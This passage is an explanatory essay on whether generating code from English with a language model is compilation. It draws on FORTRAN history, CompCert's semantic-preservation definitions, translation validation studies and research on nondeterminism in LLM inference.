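# Does Generating Code from English with a Language Model Count as Compilation?

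## What do people mean when they call English a programming language?

A programming language is an artificial notation for telling a computer what to do. Since about 2023, more and more people have made software without writing in one. They describe what they want in English or another natural language, and a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, writes the program. Many of them say that English has become a programming language. Some add that the model is its compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into something a machine can run. The comparison matters because hardly any programmers read what a compiler produces, so if a language model is a compiler, perhaps nobody needs to read what it produces either.

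### Compilers, language models and coding agents

A compiler is a program that translates a text in one language, the source language, into another, the target language, while keeping the behaviour that the source text defines. Take a line of C, a language from the 1970s that still underlies most operating systems:

```c
int times2(int x) { return x * 2; }
```

The line defines a function, a named piece of program, which takes a whole number and hands back twice that number. No processor can run it as it stands. Processors run machine instructions, and people who need to read those use assembly language, which gives each instruction a line of its own. For a function like this one, Baziotis (2024), in *Compiler Optimization in a Language you Can Understand*, shows a compiler producing two instructions:

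```
lea  eax, [rdi+rdi]
ret
```

The names eax and rdi stand for registers, small storage slots inside the processor. By convention, the caller puts the number in rdi and reads the result from eax. The first instruction, `lea`, adds rdi to itself and writes the sum to eax; the second returns to the caller. Chip designers intended `lea` for calculating memory addresses, but it can also add, and Godbolt (2025), in *Addressing the adding situation*, notes that using it this way often saves an instruction. The more obvious translation copies the number into eax and then adds eax to itself, which gives the same answer but takes one more instruction. The C programmer didn't mention registers and doesn't need to know that there was a choice. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the software security firm Trail of Bits, sums up a compiler's job as changing the form of a program while preserving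 its meaning.

A language model produces code, like any other text, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to each token that might come next, given the text so far. A surrounding program picks one, usually with some element of chance, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. In *How coding agents work*, Simon Willison gives the example that a model will almost certainly follow "the cat sat on the" with "mat". Similarly, after a request for a Python function that doubles a number, the model is very likely to produce `def`, the word that begins a Python function, then a name such as `double`, then a bracket, and so on until it emits a token that marks the end. Nobody writes translation rules for a language model, as people do for a C compiler. Its makers train it on enormous quantities of text, including program code, and the regularities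 it picks up are stored in billions of numerical weights.

Most people who program in English today use a coding agent, which is a language model that edits files, runs code and reads the results in a loop until it judges a task done. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* gives Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI as examples, and defines an agent as software that runs "tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In the loop Willison (2025) describes, a person poses a task, and the agent writes some code and runs it. If errors come back, the agent edits the code and tries again. It may also search the web for documentation. It continues until it reaches what Willison calls a loosely defined "done", whereas a C compiler finishes when it has translated the whole source text.

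The loop lets people build a program without looking at its code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named this practice "vibe coding" in a post on 2 February 2025. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, quotes the post's advice to "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy described accepting every change unread, pasting error messages back without comment, and asking for random changes until a stubborn bug went away. Karpathy recommended this for throwaway weekend projects and conceded that it was "not really coding". In a retrospective a year later, reproduced in TeamDay's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, Karpathy called the post a "throwaway tweet". By then Collins English Dictionary had made "vibe coding" its Word of the Year for 2025.

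The meaning of "vibe coding" blurred as the term caught on. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, drew on 239 sources to define it, and 69% of them described it simply as getting from natural language to code. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, complains that it is a "suitcase term" that people apply to both weekend hacks and disciplined engineering. Willison had defined it more narrowly in March 2025. He wrote that someone who has reviewed, tested and understood every line is using the model as a typing assistant, not vibe coding, even if the model wrote all the code. His definition is more useful here because it depends on whether anyone reads the code. In that sense, vibe coding means building software by prompting a model and judging the result by running it.

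### From FORTRAN to "human"

People have hoped to do without code for about as long as code has existed. IBM (1954) circulated a preliminary report on FORTRAN, a system that would let scientists write something close to ordinary mathematical formulas and would turn them into instructions for the company's 704 computer. The report promised that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". According to the report, a hand-coded program usually had at least five times as many characters as the FORTRAN statement of the same problem, and sometimes twenty times as many. Analysis and programming made up less than 25% of the cost of solving a typical problem. People's time for coding and debugging made up more than 25%, and the rest was split about equally between machine time for debugging and machine time for the actual run. Eliminating coding and debugging would therefore cut the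 cost by more than half.

Hans Hüttel's column *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models* quotes the promise to eliminate coding and debugging and observes that it did not come true. That observation is perhaps half right, because "coding" had a narrower meaning in 1954. The IBM report lists it separately from "analysis and programming". A set of course notes from the same year, *Digital Computers Advanced Coding Techniques* (1954), puts it third of eight steps, after analysing the problem and planning, and counts it among the "essentially routine operations" that a machine might take over. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) gives the team's aim as having the 704 "code problems for itself" as well as human coders did, "but without the errors". Coding in the sense of turning a finished plan into machine instructions by hand did become rare, but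 debugging did not. The word "coding" came to mean writing FORTRAN and its successors, and the next generation promised to eliminate that work too.

FORTRAN looked like algebra, while COBOL, a business language that followed a few years later, was meant to look like English. Hackaday's *Programming in Plain English* (2020) quotes a typical COBOL statement: MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAYAMOUNT. But a COBOL compiler accepts only a fixed set of such forms. Jean Sammet, who had helped design COBOL, wanted to go beyond them. Sammet's *The use of English as a programming language* (1966) is, according to its abstract, "a personal plea" for programming in English or any other natural language. Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of computer science, later called the idea foolish.

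Language models revived the idea of English as a programming language. In July 2020, shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Osama Qarem wrote that using the model would still be programming, but in a language whose syntax was English, and that people would have to learn to debug their English based on how GPT-3 interpreted it (quoted in Hüttel's column). Something like this happened in a 2022 study cited in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026). The participants treated prompts as a new notation and worked out an ad hoc "syntax" for it, along with ways to debug their own prose.

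The best-known version of the claim is from 24 January 2023, when Karpathy (2023) posted, "The hottest new programming language is English". A follow-up thread the next month, in which Karpathy listed the work behind the post, suggests that the English text is itself the program and the model is the machine that runs it, with no Python involved, although the post is now usually read as a remark about generating Python or JavaScript. Hardly anything in the thread concerns writing code. One item is a voice assistant whose behaviour consists of English instructions to GPT. Another is a web service with no server program, in which the model itself alters the stored data according to an English description. The thread also repeats an earlier post in which Karpathy calls GPT a general-purpose computer that "runs the program by completing the document". Karpathy still held this view in June 2025,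 when the talk *Software Is Changing (Again)* (Karpathy, 2025) described language models as a new kind of computer that people program in English.

An interpreter is a machine that carries out a program directly, without first translating the whole of it into another language. So the slogan began as a claim about interpretation, and other people later brought in the comparison to a compiler. The difference matters in practice because someone who asks a model to sort a list gets one sorted list, while someone who asks for a sorting program gets code that will run thousands of times without the model, on inputs nobody had in mind when making the request.

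Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, gave the slogan its broadest form at London Tech Week on 9 June 2025. "This new programming language is called 'human'", Huang said, according to Newsio's *Nvidia's Huang says programming AI is now like training a person* (2025). Huang meant that more people could now program, since few know C++ or Python but "everybody" knows human, as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's CEO Says It No Longer Matters If You Never Learned*. Karpathy had made a similar forecast in a 2023 thread, of about 1.5 billion programmers. IBM had likewise expected FORTRAN to open the 704 to far more people with far less training. Some years after Karpathy's post, TechRadar was still featuring the slogan, in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy*.

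### The argument from assembly

Vivek Haldar, a software engineer, extends Karpathy's line to compilers in *LLMs are compilers*. He argues that a language model translates English into a high-level language, just as a C++ compiler translates a high-level language into assembly. The skill of writing assembly stopped mattering once good compilers could produce fast assembly, and nobody now proposes that programmers go back to it. In his view, Python and Java are also becoming languages that are generated from a higher-level one instead of written by hand.

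Haldar's evidence dates from 2022 and early 2023 and looks modest now. GitHub's Copilot, an early coding assistant, had solved half of a set of beginners' programming exercises at the first attempt, and 60% of the remainder after someone reworded the exercise. A research system called Parsel had turned four lines of structured English into 114 lines of Python. Developers who got wrong code from coding assistants tended to change the prompt or start over rather than debug the code. This is the most interesting finding, because a C programmer also fixes a faulty program by editing the source and letting the compiler regenerate the assembly. Haldar did not say that models were already reliable enough, but predicted that they would be "sooner or later", and that this would make them truly compilers.

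Marcondes, Almeida and Novais (2023), in *Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to generations of programming languages. They count punch cards as the first generation, assembly as the second and high-level languages as the third, and suggest that natural language, translated by a model, might be the fourth. They describe the paper as speculative. They also say that ChatGPT is not a compiler, because a compiler of any generation should produce something executable and ChatGPT produces intermediate code. In the imagined system, programmers would edit the generated code no more often than they now edit assembly, and would correct the prompt if the finished program misbehaved.

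Marcondes and colleagues also report a small trial in which they gave ChatGPT a beginners' exercise about five soldiers who fetch cookies for the Queen of Hearts and must find out which of them brought the most. The first time, the model asked for details that the exercise had left out. The second time, in a fresh session, it assumed them and wrote the Python. Marcondes and colleagues infer that an ordinary compiler is a deterministic translator and a language model a probabilistic one, and suggest that a fixed internal state might remove the variation. They still want their fourth-generation compiler to ask the programmer about ambiguous or incomplete requests. This would be new for a compiler, since ordinary compilers report errors in the source text but do not ask what the programmer had in mind.

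By February 2026 the argument had moved from what models might do to how teams should organise around them. In *Coding agents as the new compilers*, Dash (2026) recalls veteran programmers who at first checked the assembly their compilers produced to see whether they liked it, but stopped as they came to trust the system. Most programmers now treat the compiler's output as a black box, and Dash thinks they may come to treat all code the same way. Elegant Python would then be like hand-tuned assembly, still in demand for special jobs but otherwise seldom missed.

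In Dash's picture, the human team writes specifications that fix what the program must do. It gives the agents enough context to succeed and enough resources to produce redundant versions of the code, because some will fail. It also enforces tests, including tests by human beings with "a named, accountable party". People who use a C compiler test their programs too, but they are mostly looking for their own mistakes. Dash's team must also guard against mistakes in the translation, and it has somebody to answer for them. This may be a temporary precaution, like experienced programmers' checks of the assembly their compilers produced, or it may be a sign that something other than compilation is going on. The history of assembly can't settle which, because it shows only that programmers came to trust compilers, not why compilers deserved that trust.

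### Three claims under one slogan

People who call English a programming language may mean any of three things: that prompting raises the level of abstraction at which people work, that generated code is becoming an intermediate product nobody reads, or that the model is a compiler in the technical sense. *Code Semantic Zooming* (2025) states that natural language has "effectively become a new programming language", then describes it as ambiguous, underspecified and lacking the precise syntax and semantics of Python or C. These statements need not conflict, because English could be a programming language in one of these senses and not another. The three claims probably seem like one because all three eventually held for FORTRAN. But the first two can be true without the third. A client who commissions a program from a software firm works at a high level of abstraction and never reads the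 code, yet nobody calls the firm a compiler.

Raising the level of abstraction means letting people leave out details that they used to have to supply. The writer must be able to forget those details safely, as a C programmer can forget about registers because the answer is the same whichever ones the compiler uses. Length alone doesn't show this. English does very well by IBM's measure of length, since Parsel's ratio of 114 lines from four is better than FORTRAN's best, but "Build me an online shop" is also shorter than any program that would satisfy it. An English request omits some details that can be safely forgotten and some that cannot. Marcondes and colleagues give the example of a conference website that must send each new participant an e-mail with a confirmation link. The request does not specify which server should run the service or what the e-mail should contain. The participants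 may never notice the server, but they will read the e-mail, and its wording is a design decision, a choice that changes what the finished program does for its users. For the abstraction claim to hold as strongly as it did for FORTRAN, the model would have to settle such decisions in ways that the person who made the request would accept, or else refer them back to that person.

The claim is already true in a weaker sense, because people can get working software while writing far less of the code themselves. José Valim (2026), in *Evolving programming languages in the AI era*, assumes that agents already write most of the code on many teams. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *LLMs as Compilers* points out that English-like languages never let just anyone program, probably because syntax was a smaller obstacle than thinking about algorithms and unusual cases. This older doubt is now somewhat weaker,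 because a language model does some of that thinking, for better or worse, while COBOL left all of it to the programmer. Huang's "everybody" therefore has a chance to program that Sammet's readers never had.

The claim about unread code concerns habits. It would be true if people made corrections only in the request, never in the code, and could delete the generated program and make it again from the text they had kept, as a C programmer can with a compiled file. Practice is moving that way, unevenly. *Coding After Coders* (2026) describes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, dictating tasks into a phone while ten agents work on the product; Cherny no longer writes any of its code by hand. Huntley (2026), in *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable*, has not written code by hand for two years either, and holds that code need no longer be readable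 by a human so long as it is explainable to one. People who stop writing code may still read it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, studied videos of long vibe coding sessions in which programmers thought aloud. Although vibe coders supposedly ignore the code, these programmers scanned it quickly between prompts and sometimes edited it themselves. The videos are from the early months of the practice, and the agents have improved a great deal since. Still, a habit of not reading code could spread for bad reasons as well as good ones. The analogy with assembly would justify the habit only if leaving the generated code unread were about as safe as leaving assembly unread.

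Calling English a programming language depends on the claim that the model is a compiler. In the most general sense, as Haldar remarks in *Metaphors for thinking about LLMs*, a compiler is any translator from one language to another. A language model fits that definition, as does anyone who translates a French novel into English, but the definition doesn't settle whether to check the result. The Shostack blog treats English as the source and Python as an intermediate language, and leaves the rest to an ordinary compiler or interpreter. This answers the complaint of Marcondes and colleagues that ChatGPT stops at intermediate code. Those who flatly deny that the model is a compiler tend to have a different objection. *I still care about the code*, for example, calls language models "inferrers" and reserves the name "compiler" for tools with repeatable, predictable output. Haldar also names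 this as the obvious objection and passes on the answer of Marcondes and colleagues, which is to feed errors back to correct the code or the prompt.

The technical sense requires more than repeatability. The source text must have a meaning that determines, before translation, what the program may and may not do when it runs. The output must stay within that meaning, and any departure counts as a fault in the translator. This is easy to check with `times2`. If the compiled program returned three times the number, anyone with the definition of C could show that the compiler had a bug. For English to be a source language in the same sense, a stranger with only the request and the finished program would have to be able to identify a mistranslation without asking the requester what they had meant.

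## What does a compiler guarantee, and what does it decide for itself?

Proving a compiler correct requires an exact definition of a correct translation. Xavier Leroy and colleagues needed one for CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C that they began at INRIA, the French research institute for computing. CompCert has a computer-checked mathematical proof of its correctness, which is defined as semantic preservation. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy develops this definition from a simpler one that doesn't work.

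The definition compares programs by their observable behaviour, which is what the outside world can see when they run, since a C text and an assembly text have hardly a symbol in common. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, this includes whether the program stops or runs forever, whether it stops normally or on an error, and all its input and output in order. One behaviour of a greeting program might be "read Ada, print Hello Ada, stop normally". A formal semantics defines mathematically which behaviours each program in a language can have. CompCert has one for C and one for each kind of assembly language it produces.

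Running time and memory use don't count as observable behavior, which occasionally matters. Trail of Bits gives the example of cryptographic code, which must take the same time on every input because an attacker could otherwise work out a password from differences in timing. Standard C gives programmers no way to request this, so a compiler that speeds up such code on some inputs may make it insecure without breaking its guarantee.

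### From the same behaviour to permitted behaviour

Leroy writes S for the source program, C for the compiled code (not the language C) and B for a behaviour. The expression S ⇓ B means that S, when run, can behave in the way B describes. The strictest form of semantic preservation is then:

∀B, S ⇓ B ⇔ C ⇓ B

In words: for every behaviour B, the source program can show B if and only if the compiled code can. This is probably what most people have in mind when they say that a compiler doesn't change what a program does. Leroy rejects it as too strong to be usable, and a short C program shows why:

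```c
int f(void) { printf("f"); return 1; }
int g(void) { printf("g"); return 2; }
int main(void) { return f() + g(); }
```

Each function prints its own letter and returns a number, and the program returns their sum, 3. The C standard does not fix which function is called first, so the program may print either "fg" or "gf" before it returns 3. Celeste (2026), in *Strict order of expression evaluation*, a paper for the committee that maintains the standard, uses almost the same example and confirms that either order conforms. But machine instructions have to come in some order, so the compiler must pick one. If it puts the call to f first, the compiled code prints "fg" every time. Printing "gf" is then a behaviour of S but not of C, so the translation is wrong under the strict form. A compiler could satisfy the strict form only by producing a program that can still behave either way, perhaps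 by choosing the order at random on each run, which nobody wants.

Errors cause a second problem for the strict form. Suppose a C program divides by a number that happens to be zero and never uses the result. Division by zero is undefined behaviour in C, which means the language definition places no requirements on what the program does. Leroy says that such a program can "go wrong". Compilers routinely delete calculations whose results are never used, and deleting this one also removes the error. The compiled code can no longer go wrong although the source program can, so under the strict form a harmless improvement again counts as a mistranslation.

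Leroy therefore relaxes the definition:

S safe ⇒ (∀B, C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B)

"S safe" means that no possible behaviour of S goes wrong. The arrow ⇒ means "implies", ∀B means "for every behaviour B", and C ⇓ B means "the compiled code can show B". The whole line means that if the source program can never go wrong, then every behaviour the compiled code can show is one the source program can show too. The inner arrow runs only from the compiled code to the source, so the compiled code may show fewer behaviours than the source program allows, but no new ones. A compiled program that always prints "fg" passes, as does one that always prints "gf", but one that prints "ff" or returns 4 fails. A safe program also can't be compiled into one that goes wrong, because going wrong is itself a behaviour and S does not have it.

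Taken literally, the condition "S safe" means that if any possible run of a program goes wrong, the guarantee covers none of its runs. Since 2010, CompCert has had an additional theorem that covers unsafe programs up to the point where they go wrong, according to Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2019) in *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation*. Leroy (2016), in *Formally verifying a compiler*, calls this the more useful interpretation. If the source program prints a line and then divides by zero, the compiled code must print the line too, but may do anything after that. *Combining Small-Step and Big-Step Semantics to Verify Loop Optimizations* (2026) adopts the same rule. The C standard guarantees less. *Basics of Integer Overflow*, from GNU, the project behind the gcc compiler, warns that a program may misbehave even before it reaches the faulty operation.

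### Choices inside a boundary

The order of f and g is unspecified behaviour, which means the language definition permits several results and lets the compiler choose one. The standard, as quoted in Shape of Code, offers two or more possibilities and "imposes no further requirements on which is chosen". Leroy counts six valid outputs for a sum with three printing functions, one for each order.

Unspecified behaviour is easy to confuse with undefined behaviour, because the programmer can't predict the result of either. *Non-determinism and sequence points in C* (2013), a blog post from INRIA's Gallium research group, shows the difference with the expression `(x = 3) + (x = 4)`. A version of gcc from that time gave a sum of 8 and left x as 4, although doing the assignments in either order would give a sum of 7. C forbids a program to change the same variable twice within an expression like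 this one, so the behaviour is undefined and the compiler may produce any result. The order of the calls in `f() + g()` is only unspecified, so the standard permits exactly two behaviours and any other would be a compiler bug.

Compilers also make many choices that don't affect a program's observable behaviour. The assembly for `times2` could double a number with one instruction or two. CompCert's later stages start with an unlimited supply of imaginary registers, one for each intermediate result, and must fit them into the processor's few real ones. Two results can share a register if the program never needs both at once. Results that don't fit go into memory, which is slower. There may be thousands of workable arrangements, and the program behaves the same observable way under all of them.

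Memory layout is a less clear-cut case. Suppose a record has a one-byte letter grade followed by a four-byte price. CompCert stores the fields in the order they are declared and leaves three unused bytes between them, so the price starts at an address divisible by four. This layout doesn't affect the output of a program that only reads and writes grades and prices. But a C program can also print the record's size in bytes, here 8, and then the layout does affect the output. The size of the type `long` can affect output in the same way, since it is four bytes on some of CompCert's target processors and eight on others. The C standard leaves such choices to each implementation, and CompCert's manual lists the choices CompCert makes.

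In each of these cases the language definition sets the permitted behaviours before the compiler runs, and the compiler chooses among them. Celeste proposes narrowing that choice by having C evaluate most expressions from left to right, as Java, Rust and Python already do. If the committee agrees, any compiler whose output prints "gf" will have a bug, even though neither the compiler nor the program will have changed. Programmers can already fix the order by calling f in one statement and g in the next. Celeste notes that widely used coding guidelines require this, so in careful C programs the compiler's choice seldom has a noticeable effect.

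### The increment function

The usable definition can also settle a dispute about language models. Many doubts about them concern the vagueness of English, and Trail of Bits removes that difficulty by starting from code. It asked three models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, to translate this C function into Python:

```c
int increment(int n) { return n + 1; }
```

All three gave the same answer:

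```python
def increment(n: int) -> int:
    return n + 1
```

Trail of Bits argues that the meaning has subtly changed and that none of the models detected the change. A C `int` has a fixed size, 32 bits on most machines, so the largest value it can hold is 2,147,483,647, and adding one overflows. Python's integers grow as needed, so the Python function returns 2,147,483,648.

This is, however, a correct translation under Leroy's usable form. For every n below the largest `int`, both functions return n + 1. For the largest, the C standard makes the overflow undefined, so a program that makes this call is not safe, and the definition allows any translation of it, whether it returns a larger number or crashes. The Python function accepts numbers that no `int` could hold, but a faithful translation of a safe C program would never pass it one. So the Python version agrees with the C version wherever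 the C version has a defined result, and a C compiler guarantees no more than that. Trail of Bits observes that infinitely many Python programs match the C function on all valid inputs. All three models produced one of them, though Trail of Bits also notes that a model is not guaranteed to do so.

Whether the three models mistranslated the C function depends on which definition of C applies. In CompCert's dialect, signed overflow wraps around, so adding one to the largest `int` gives the smallest, −2,147,483,648. The C function then has a defined result for every input, and the Python function returns a different result for one of them, so the models did mistranslate it. In standard C, the same translation would be wrong if the function used `unsigned` integers. These wrap around by definition, so adding one to the largest 32-bit value gives zero, while Python's `n + 1` gives 4,294,967,296.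 The concern is therefore reasonable, even though the signed example does not demonstrate it in standard C. Trail of Bits does not report testing either variant, so it is unknown whether the models would have added wrapping where the definition requires it.

Trail of Bits also argues that no model could translate the function exactly without knowing what its developer expected. The developer may have read the assembly, seen the number wrap around, and relied on this elsewhere, but an ordinary C compiler doesn't have that information either. GNU's *Signed Overflow Examples* explains that many C programs relied on wrapping, which worked until compilers began to optimise on the assumption that signed overflow never happens. Under the C standard, the programs were at fault. A C compiler preserves the meaning that the definition of C gives the source text, which may differ from what the programmer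 intended.

So the example does not distinguish language models from compilers. It is also weak evidence for the models, since one correct answer about a one-line function doesn't guarantee that the next will be correct. It does show how useful a defined source language is. A reader can use the C standard and one awkward number to decide whether the Python is faithful, without asking the developer or knowing how the models produced it.

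### Two routes to trust

Leroy describes two ways to justify believing that a particular translation is correct, which a definition of correctness doesn't do on its own. Both treat the compiler as a function, Comp, that takes a source program S and returns either OK(C), where C is the compiled code, or Error. The sign ≈ stands for semantic preservation.

A verified compiler comes with a proof of this statement:

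∀S, C, Comp(S) = OK(C) ⇒ S ≈ C

The guarantee is that whenever the compiler accepts a program S and returns code C, the code preserves the behaviour of S. This rules out wrong code that arrives without a warning, but it doesn't limit how many programs the compiler can reject. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the guarantee and be useless, and CompCert itself rejects any function with more than four gigabytes of local variables. Proving the guarantee in advance for every possible source program takes a lot of work. When Leroy wrote the paper, CompCert had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the language of Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs. The compiler's own algorithms made up 14% of those lines and the correctness proof 76%.

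The second way leaves the translator unproved and checks its output each time. A validator is a checker that compares a translator's output with its source and rejects output it cannot show to be faithful. It is a verified validator if it comes with a proof of its own:

∀S, C, Validate(S, C) = true ⇒ S ≈ C

Leroy then combines an unverified compiler, Comp, with a verified validator to make a new compiler, Comp′:

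Comp′(S) = OK(C) when both Comp(S) = OK(C) and Validate(S, C) = true; in every other case, Comp′(S) = Error

Comp′ first runs the untrusted translator, Comp. If Comp fails, so does Comp′. Otherwise, Comp′ passes the source S and the generated code C to the validator, and releases C only if the validator returns true. This makes Comp′ a verified compiler, as Leroy (2009) proves in one line in *A formally verified compiler back-end*. If Comp′ releases C, the validator returned true, and a verified validator returns true only if S ≈ C. The proof doesn't depend on how Comp works, so Comp could be a conventional compiler, a random generator of assembly code, or a language model. However, Comp′ rejects some good code, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether one preserves the behavior of the other.

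CompCert itself uses this construction to assign registers. It treats the task as colouring a map, where results needed at the same time are neighbours, registers are colours, and neighbours must have different colours. Because good colouring methods are hard to prove correct but a finished colouring is easy to check, an unproved program does the colouring and a small verified checker tests it. The checker tests that no neighbours share a place, that no result is in a register it has to avoid, and that whole and fractional numbers are in registers of the right kind. If a test fails, compilation stops.

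In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) took the same approach with a language model as the translator. The model translated 519 small C programs, averaging 13 lines, into Rust, a newer language that rules out many memory errors. For each pair, a second model tried to prove that every behaviour of the Rust program is also a behaviour of the C program, and the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checked the proof. Nobody has to trust either model, because a faulty proof fails the check. The second model produced valid proofs for 486 of the translations. Unsupported features stopped 7 attempts, and for the other 26 the model found an input on which the two programs seemed to differ.

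Only three of those 26 were real mistranslations, and all three need unusual conditions to appear. One appears only with strings of more than four billion characters. The C program's counter is too small for that length and wraps around, so the program copies only the first few characters, while the Rust program works through the whole string and stops with an error. The other two differ only when the computer runs out of memory. The remaining 23 were false alarms, 20 of them from signed overflow. Kim and colleagues compared the programs after ordinary compilers had turned both into LLVM IR, an intermediate language. By then the C compiler had sometimes replaced an undefined overflow with ordinary wrapping, so the Rust version seemed wrong for departing from behavior that the C source didn't guarantee. As with the increment function, whether the translation is correct depends on which text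 defines the program's behavior, here the C source or the LLVM IR.

The same study shows that the strict form rejects some faithful translations in practice. An older tool, VERT, checks whether the two programs give equal outputs, not whether the source permits the translation's output. For this reason alone, it rejected 32 translations that Kim and colleagues had proved faithful. In a typical case, the C program runs into undefined behaviour and the Rust program stops with an error message.

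Models can also supply proofs that a conventional compiler's changes are correct. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 148 rewritings of LLVM IR, half of them valid and half faulty. A model proposed proofs or counterexamples, and the proof assistant Lean checked them. Together they proved all 74 valid rewritings correct and refuted all but one of the faulty ones.

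### What a source language must supply

Neither route removes the need for trust. Even with the proof of CompCert, Leroy writes, one must still trust the formal definitions of C and assembly, some unproved parts of the compiler, the software that turns the proved parts into a running program, and Coq. The definitions are perhaps the most delicate, because a perfect proof about the wrong definition of C would be of little use. One of the unproved parts was the parser, which turns the characters of a C file into a structured tree. Leroy remarks that it is hard even to define semantic preservation for a parser, because the text seems to have no meaning apart from that of the tree the parser builds.

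That difficulty would arise for any text whose meaning depends on its translator. The definition applies only if the source text's behaviours, however many, are fixed before translation begins. Leroy (2009) imagines a source program that prints 7 and compiled code that prints 11. Either number would satisfy a customer who asked only for a prime, but the compiler has failed because the source program allows only 7. Suppose instead that the source text is the phrase "print a prime number", and its behaviours are all runs that print one prime and stop. Then 7 and 11 are both faithful translations, and 12 is not. Vagueness alone would not disqualify a source language, provided that something other than the translator determines which outputs are acceptable.

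A correctness guarantee must also be one that the compiler's output could fail to meet. Abate and colleagues study compilers whose source and target programs can have different kinds of behaviour, for instance because only the compiled program can run out of memory. Someone must then state which source behaviours correspond to which target behaviours, and a careless choice can make the guarantee trivial. If every source behaviour corresponds to every target behaviour, every compiler is correct. The same happens, less obviously, if two behaviours correspond whenever some program can show the first and its compiled version can show the second, because the compiler is then judged against its own output. Taking an English request to mean whatever the model makes of it is a rule of this kind, since no program the model could write would count as a mistranslation.

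## Is the difference that compilers are deterministic and reliable?

The most common objection to calling a language model a compiler is that compilers are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and language models are not. Trail of Bits grants that C and prompting both raise the level of abstraction, but holds that determinism matters more. Running the same prompt twice will probably produce different code. For example, a request to "add error handling to this function" might produce code that catches exceptions on one run and code that only writes to a log on the next. Trail of Bits switches between this objection and another, that models do not guarantee semantic preservation, but a translator can have either property without the other.

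### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation is deliberate, because models usually pick each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, responded to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's place of birth, which 992 runs gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

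The cause is rounding. Computers store fractional numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model performs a huge number of additions for each token. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor splits up the additions. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at a busy hour than at a quiet one. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks first, and every later token is then based on different text. In some models, each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice of sub-network can also depend on other people's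 requests.

Coding agents magnify these differences because each step builds on the last. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of agents based on three open models, with each configuration attempting 500 tasks from real software projects ten times. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and led to different solutions. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of the same configuration, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread.

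The model itself also changes. Trail of Bits points out that updates alter a model's output even at temperature 0. Suppliers label their versions, so a programmer can request a particular one, but *Revisiting Quantum Code Generation* (2026) warns that the supplier may retire that version. A C programmer, by contrast, can keep using an old compiler as long as there is a machine to run it.

### Making models repeatable

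Engineers have removed much of this variation since 2025. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines that add up numbers so that the order of addition no longer depends on batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. A job that took 26 seconds with the ordinary software took 42 with the new routines. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for running models on servers. SGLang also made deliberate randomness repeatable. The user supplies a seed, a number from which the program derives its random choices, and the same prompt with the same seed gives the same text even above temperature 0.

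*LLM-42* (2026) argues that fixing the order of additions everywhere is too restrictive. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), it proposes instead to generate text the fast way, check it, and go back where the check fails, but only for requests that must be repeatable. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) fixes the order across different types of processor as well.

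Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, found remaining gaps in the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, a similar program, by making the programs process the same text in different ways, such as all at once or in pieces. Three of the four configurations gave identical numbers throughout with the model Llama 3.1, but all four showed mismatches with Gemma 3. The researchers' own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons, and they proved that neither scheduling nor other users' requests can change its results. The proof assumes, among other things, that the compiler for the processor's routines works correctly.

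A supplier could therefore offer a largely deterministic model today, though it would run more slowly. If determinism were all that separated language models from compilers, changing a server setting would nearly turn a model into a compiler.

### How much the programs differ

A model with repeatable output may still return very different programs for requests that differ only in wording. Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026), in *Code Roulette*, measured this with four models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They altered a growing share of each request with typing errors, synonyms or paraphrases, and generated each program five times at temperature 0. They compared the programs' syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program fit together, on a scale where 1 means identical. Typing errors had the largest effect. With 60% of the characters wrong, similarity fell to about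 0.3 for every model, which is unsurprising because such a request is unreadable. With synonyms, similarity dropped sharply at first and then levelled off, ending just below 0.5 for two models and staying above 0.6 for Gemini.

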